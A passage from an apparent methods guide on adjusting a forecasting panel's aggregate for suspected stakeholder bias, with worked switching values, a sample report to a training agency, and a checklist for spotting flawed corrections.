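The range of corrected figures comes next, with the assumption behind each one. Readers should not treat the rows of such a table as votes. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the "illusion of probability", in which people think a result is more likely to be right because more of the analyses produce it. Five of the seven results in this section's main table are below 50%, partly because most of the methods reduce the employees' influence. An analyst could add four more versions of accuracy weighting and get a majority above 50%.

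The analyst should also say whether any decision changes within the range. HM Treasury requires officials to calculate at least one switching value, the point at which a decision changes, for the option they prefer. For the training agency's threshold of 40%, the switching value of k is 0.69. If k is lower, the corrected mean stays above 40% and the agency should stop funding the courses.

Medical researchers use a similar method when they combine clinical trials that may be biased. In *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017) calculate how large a bias would have to be to change the recommended treatment, without trying to estimate the actual bias. They point out that a trial's high risk of bias matters little if the trial hardly influences the recommendation.

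Their approach shows that the panel's mean would fall to 40% only if the four employees' forecasts were 25 points too high on average. Correcting any one employee's forecast could not lower the mean that far, because even replacing the highest forecast, 80%, with zero would leave it at 42.2%. The agency therefore does not need to investigate any one person's shareholdings in detail.

With a threshold of 50%, the switching value would be only 0.07. The decision would then change under almost any correction, so the analyst should say that the panel cannot settle it. A different panel could also give a different answer without any change in bias. Replacing one typical academic with one typical employee would raise the plain mean by 4.4 points.

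A short report to the agency might read as follows.

The panel's mean forecast was 51% and its median was 45%. Employees averaged 71%, academics 32% and other forecasters 40%. Before seeing the forecasts, we decided to test bias shares from 0 to 1 for the employees, which gives combined forecasts from 51% (no bias) down to 35% (all bias). The combined forecast stays above your 40% threshold unless bias explains more than about 69% of the gap between employees and the rest of the panel. If the academics are also biased, but towards low forecasts, a bias share of 0.5 for both groups gives 46%.

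The outcome in 2030 will not be enough to show which method was best. If the milestone happens, the method that gave 57.3% will have the best Brier score in the table, and if it doesn't, the one that gave 35% will. On any single question, the method that gave the actual outcome the highest probability scores best, so comparing methods requires many questions.

### Checking someone else's correction

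The following checklist is for readers of a corrected aggregate who did not see how the analyst made it.

| Possible error | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Hiding the size of the correction | The report gives only a "bias-adjusted" figure, without the original mean or the group means |
| Treating the whole gap as bias | The corrected figure equals the mean of the people outside the suspected group |
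| Correcting twice for one stake | The corrected figure lies beyond the mean of the people outside the suspected group |
| Correcting only one side | Every adjustment moves the aggregate in the same direction, and the analyst lists no stakes for academics, sceptics or safety organisations |
| Choosing k or the groups afterwards | The report has no dated plan, uses an oddly exact k, or arrives at a figure just past a decision threshold |
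| Getting the sign wrong on a reversed question | The corrected chances of "yes" and "no" do not add up to 100% |
| Comparing answers to different questions | The groups answered on different dates or used different definitions, or the gap nearly disappears on a more precise question |
| Using accuracy on unrelated questions | The weights come from next year's test scores or the price of hydrogen, but the forecast is about 2050 |
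| Correcting a biased sample of forecasts | The forecasts come from interviews and essays, with no list of people who were asked and did not answer |
| Claiming too much precision | The result has a decimal place but no range |

An analyst who corrected twice on this panel might first halve the employees' weight, which lowers the mean to 45.4%, and then subtract the full 16.1 points that k = 1 would remove from the original mean. The result is about 29%, which is lower than the 35% from ignoring the employees altogether, so the analyst has in effect counted their high forecasts as evidence that the milestone is less likely.

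Some signs have innocent explanations. A correction may move only one way because only one group on the panel has a clear stake, and a k of 0.32 may come from a comparison with government testers. The reader should look for the record of stakes or the calculation, and repeat the correction with a different k if the report gives the group means.
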